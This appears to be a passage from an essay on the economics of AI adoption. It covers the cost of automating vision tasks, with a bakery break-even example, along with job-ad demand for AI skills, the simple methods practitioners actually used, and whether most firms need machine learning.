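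They began with O*NET, a US government database of the tasks in 1,016 occupations, and picked out by hand 420 tasks that involve judging what something looks like, such as inspecting products for damage. People familiar with each job then estimated how accurate a worker has to be. From the required accuracy, the researchers calculated how much data and computing a system would need, and they added the cost of engineers to build and maintain it. A task passed the test if:

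cost of the system over five years < cost of the labour it replaces over five years

In American businesses outside farming, 36% of jobs included at least one vision task, but only 8% included one that firms would have found worth automating. The tasks worth automating accounted for 23% of the pay for vision tasks. Vision tasks accounted for 1.6% of total pay, so those worth automating made up only 0.4% of it.

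Whether automation was profitable depended most on the firm's size. Even a firm with 5,000 employees, larger than 99.9% of American firms, could profitably automate less than a tenth of its vision work.

Some of the data behind the estimate is weak. The engineering costs came from a single project, which predicted trends over time and did not involve images. About 40% of the tasks required more than 95% accuracy, and the researchers had to extrapolate the costs for these because they had no data in that range. However, when they varied the main cost assumptions one at a time, the share worth automating never rose above 33%. A system twice as valuable as the worker it replaced would have raised the share only to 30%. The researchers did not count systems that help workers without replacing them, though such help may be the more common reason to buy AI.

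### A bakery's break-even point

Svanberg and colleagues illustrate the problem with a small bakery. Its five bakers earn $48,000 each and spend about 6% of their time checking that ingredients haven't spoiled, which a camera and a trained program could do instead:

yearly saving = 5 × $48,000 × 6% = $14,400

The study treats money that arrives later as worth 5% less for each year of waiting. Five yearly payments of $1, starting now, are then worth $4.55 today, so five years of savings are worth about $65,000. The study's engineering costs are $1,765,000 to build a system and $242,840 a year to maintain it:

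cost over five years = $1,765,000 + 4.55 × $242,840 = about $2.87 million

This excludes the bakery's data and computing costs. Each baker's checking time is worth about $13,100 over the five years, so the system breaks even at roughly 220 bakers. The study also considered a bare-bones version, with a small engineering team and free data and computing, which would cost $165,000 plus $122,840 a year and break even at about 55 bakers. Across the economy, bare-bones costs would raise the share of vision work worth automating from 23% to 49%.

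Even $14,400 may be too high an estimate. The five bakers together spend 12 hours a week on checking, and saving those hours would not let the bakery employ one fewer baker. The bakery gains only if the bakers use the time for something as valuable.

The small share of firms that cite cost as a reason for not using AI doesn't show that cost is unimportant. If the Census Bureau had asked the bakery's owner why the business did not use AI, the owner might well have ticked "not applicable" instead of "too expensive", because few people think of a $2.87 million system as something they considered and could not afford.

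### Shared systems, falling prices and general models

The price of a system matters less if many firms share it. Svanberg and colleagues calculated that if a single system did each vision task for the whole American economy, 88% of the work would be worth automating. They doubted that such sharing would happen quickly, because a program that finds broken bones in X-rays may fail to find cancer in ultrasound images, and signing up thousands of separate firms is expensive. They also simulated falling costs. If systems became 50% cheaper every year, half of the vision work would be worth automating by 2026. If they became 10% cheaper every year, the share would still be below half in 2042. In Brookings' *The Last Mile Problem in AI*, members of the team forecast a burst of automation in the tasks already worth automating, followed by a slower phase.

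Some of the same researchers have since dropped the assumption that AI must do a whole task or none of it. *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues, 2026) points out that good accuracy is often cheap, while near-perfect accuracy can cost many times more. A firm may therefore do best to let AI handle the easy cases and keep people for the rest. The paper estimates that a firm acting alone could profitably automate about 11% of vision work, mostly in this partial way. The drop from 23% doesn't show that vision systems have become less useful, because the two studies model costs differently. As in the earlier work, sharing a system among firms greatly increased the amount of work worth automating.

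General-purpose models change the sum more than cheaper engineering does, because one company pays to train the model and its customers pay only to use it. Suppose, with invented figures, that the bakery subscribes to a service that judges photographs of ingredients for $3,000 a year. The bakers still need a third of their old checking time to take the pictures and confirm the results, so they save $9,600 worth of time:

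yearly gain = $9,600 − $3,000 − cost of extra mistakes

If the service makes no extra mistakes, the bakery gains $6,600 a year, and the 220-baker threshold no longer applies. But if it sometimes passes spoiled ingredients that a baker would have caught, and each bad batch costs $2,000, four bad batches in a year would turn the gain into a loss. For a firm this small, accuracy becomes a bigger obstacle than price.

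Svanberg and colleagues expected general models to be easier to use for language than for images, because language skills transfer better between settings and firms already hold plenty of text. They doubted that such models would fully replace specialised vision systems, partly because progress seemed to be slowing. That reason has not held up, as AI has kept improving faster than most forecasters expected. Their other reason, that no general model would have seen certain private data, remains persuasive. For example, one manufacturer they studied wanted a program to identify its parts from customers' photographs of broken ones.

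JPMorganChase's *Understanding AI Use by Small Businesses* lists lack of capital, limited expertise and the cost of integration among the barriers that have slowed small firms in adopting new technologies. Subscribing to a general model greatly reduces the need for capital, but the firm still has to connect the tool to its records and decide who checks its answers.

### Demand for specialists

Job advertisements are one measure of employers' demand for AI skills. In 2025, 2.6% of American advertisements asked for at least one AI skill, compared with 1.9% in Britain and 4.7% in Singapore, according to Lightcast's *The Stanford AI Index Report 2026* (2026). Lightcast collects online job advertisements and supplies these figures to Stanford's yearly report on AI. Interview Query's *Stanford's 2026 AI Index* gives the American share as 2.5%, up 55% in a year and 297% in a decade, which implies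 about 1.6% a year earlier and 0.6% a decade earlier.

The measure is loose. Our World in Data's *Share of artificial intelligence jobs among all job postings* (2026) explains that an advertisement needs only one skill from Lightcast's list to count, and that the list covers AI ethics and governance as well as technical skills. Lightcast also tracks "ChatGPT" as a skill, so an advertisement for a copywriter who can use it might count. The company revises the list every year and added 24 skills in the latest update. Even on this broad definition, more than 97% of American advertisements listed no AI skills.

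Few firms that use AI hire anyone to run it. In the winter of 2023–24, 2.0% of them had recruited staff trained in AI, according to Bonney and colleagues. By the winter of 2025–26 the share was 1.3%, and 64.3% had not changed their operations, in WeWork's tabulation. The broader Census question brought in more light users, which probably explains the lower hiring figure. The rise in advertisements is therefore compatible with most firms not needing a specialist. Small firms can subscribe to a model that someone else built, while the companies that build models, and large firms that adapt them, compete for people with those skills.

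Job advertisements are weak evidence that an employer needs machine learning skills, since a firm may recruit AI staff to impress investors or because its competitors are doing so.

### The methods practitioners used

Before chatbots, much of the machine learning that companies used was simple. Kaggle, a Google-owned website that hosts data-science competitions, surveyed its users between 2017 and 2022. Linear and logistic regression were usually the most common methods, followed by decision trees and random forests. Regression gives each input a weight and adds up the results, for example to estimate next month's sales from price and season. A decision tree sorts cases with a series of yes-or-no questions, and a random forest combines many trees. All of these methods can run on an ordinary laptop. Neural networks, which attracted most of the publicity, were less common. The respondents were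 volunteers and included many students, so the surveys are a rough guide to what companies were doing. However, competition enthusiasts seem more likely than most analysts to favour elaborate methods, so the finding that simple ones were popular is more convincing.

Regression and decision trees are machine learning when a program fits them to examples. The surveys therefore show that many of the companies' problems did not require the most advanced kind, but not that companies could do without machine learning.

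Managers may not know that their firm uses machine learning. Among the AI-using firms in the 2023–24 Census data, 28.4% reported marketing automation and 21.6% virtual agents such as chatbots, but only 13.6% reported machine learning. Bonney and colleagues point out that marketing automation typically relies on machine learning, which may be hidden inside a product the firm bought.

### Do most companies need machine learning?

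People on technology forums often say that most companies do not need machine learning. The claim is well supported if it means that most companies do not need to build their own models. The typical firm is too small to spread the cost of building one, and few firms that use AI hire specialists for it. When companies could get machine learning only by collecting data and employing a team, having no need to build a model was nearly the same as having no need for machine learning.

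The claim is weaker if it covers products built by other companies, since any firm that relies on a spam filter already benefits from machine learning. Only about a third of American employers say they have no use for AI, although the undecided firms could give either side a majority. Firms can be wrong about what they need, and some of those planning to use AI will find that it isn't worth the trouble.

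General-purpose models have weakened the forum claim most for work with text. A company that wanted to sort customers' emails by subject once had to label thousands of old messages and train a program on them. Now it can describe the categories to a general-purpose model in a paragraph and test the results in an afternoon. Almost every business has some writing and document analysis that such a model could help with.

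The sceptics still have a good case elsewhere, both for tasks with exact rules, like calculating sales tax, and for some without them. A shop forecasting demand from three years of its own sales may do as well with a regression in a spreadsheet as with a newer method. Where a mistake is expensive and hard to spot, checking a model's work can take more time than the model saves.
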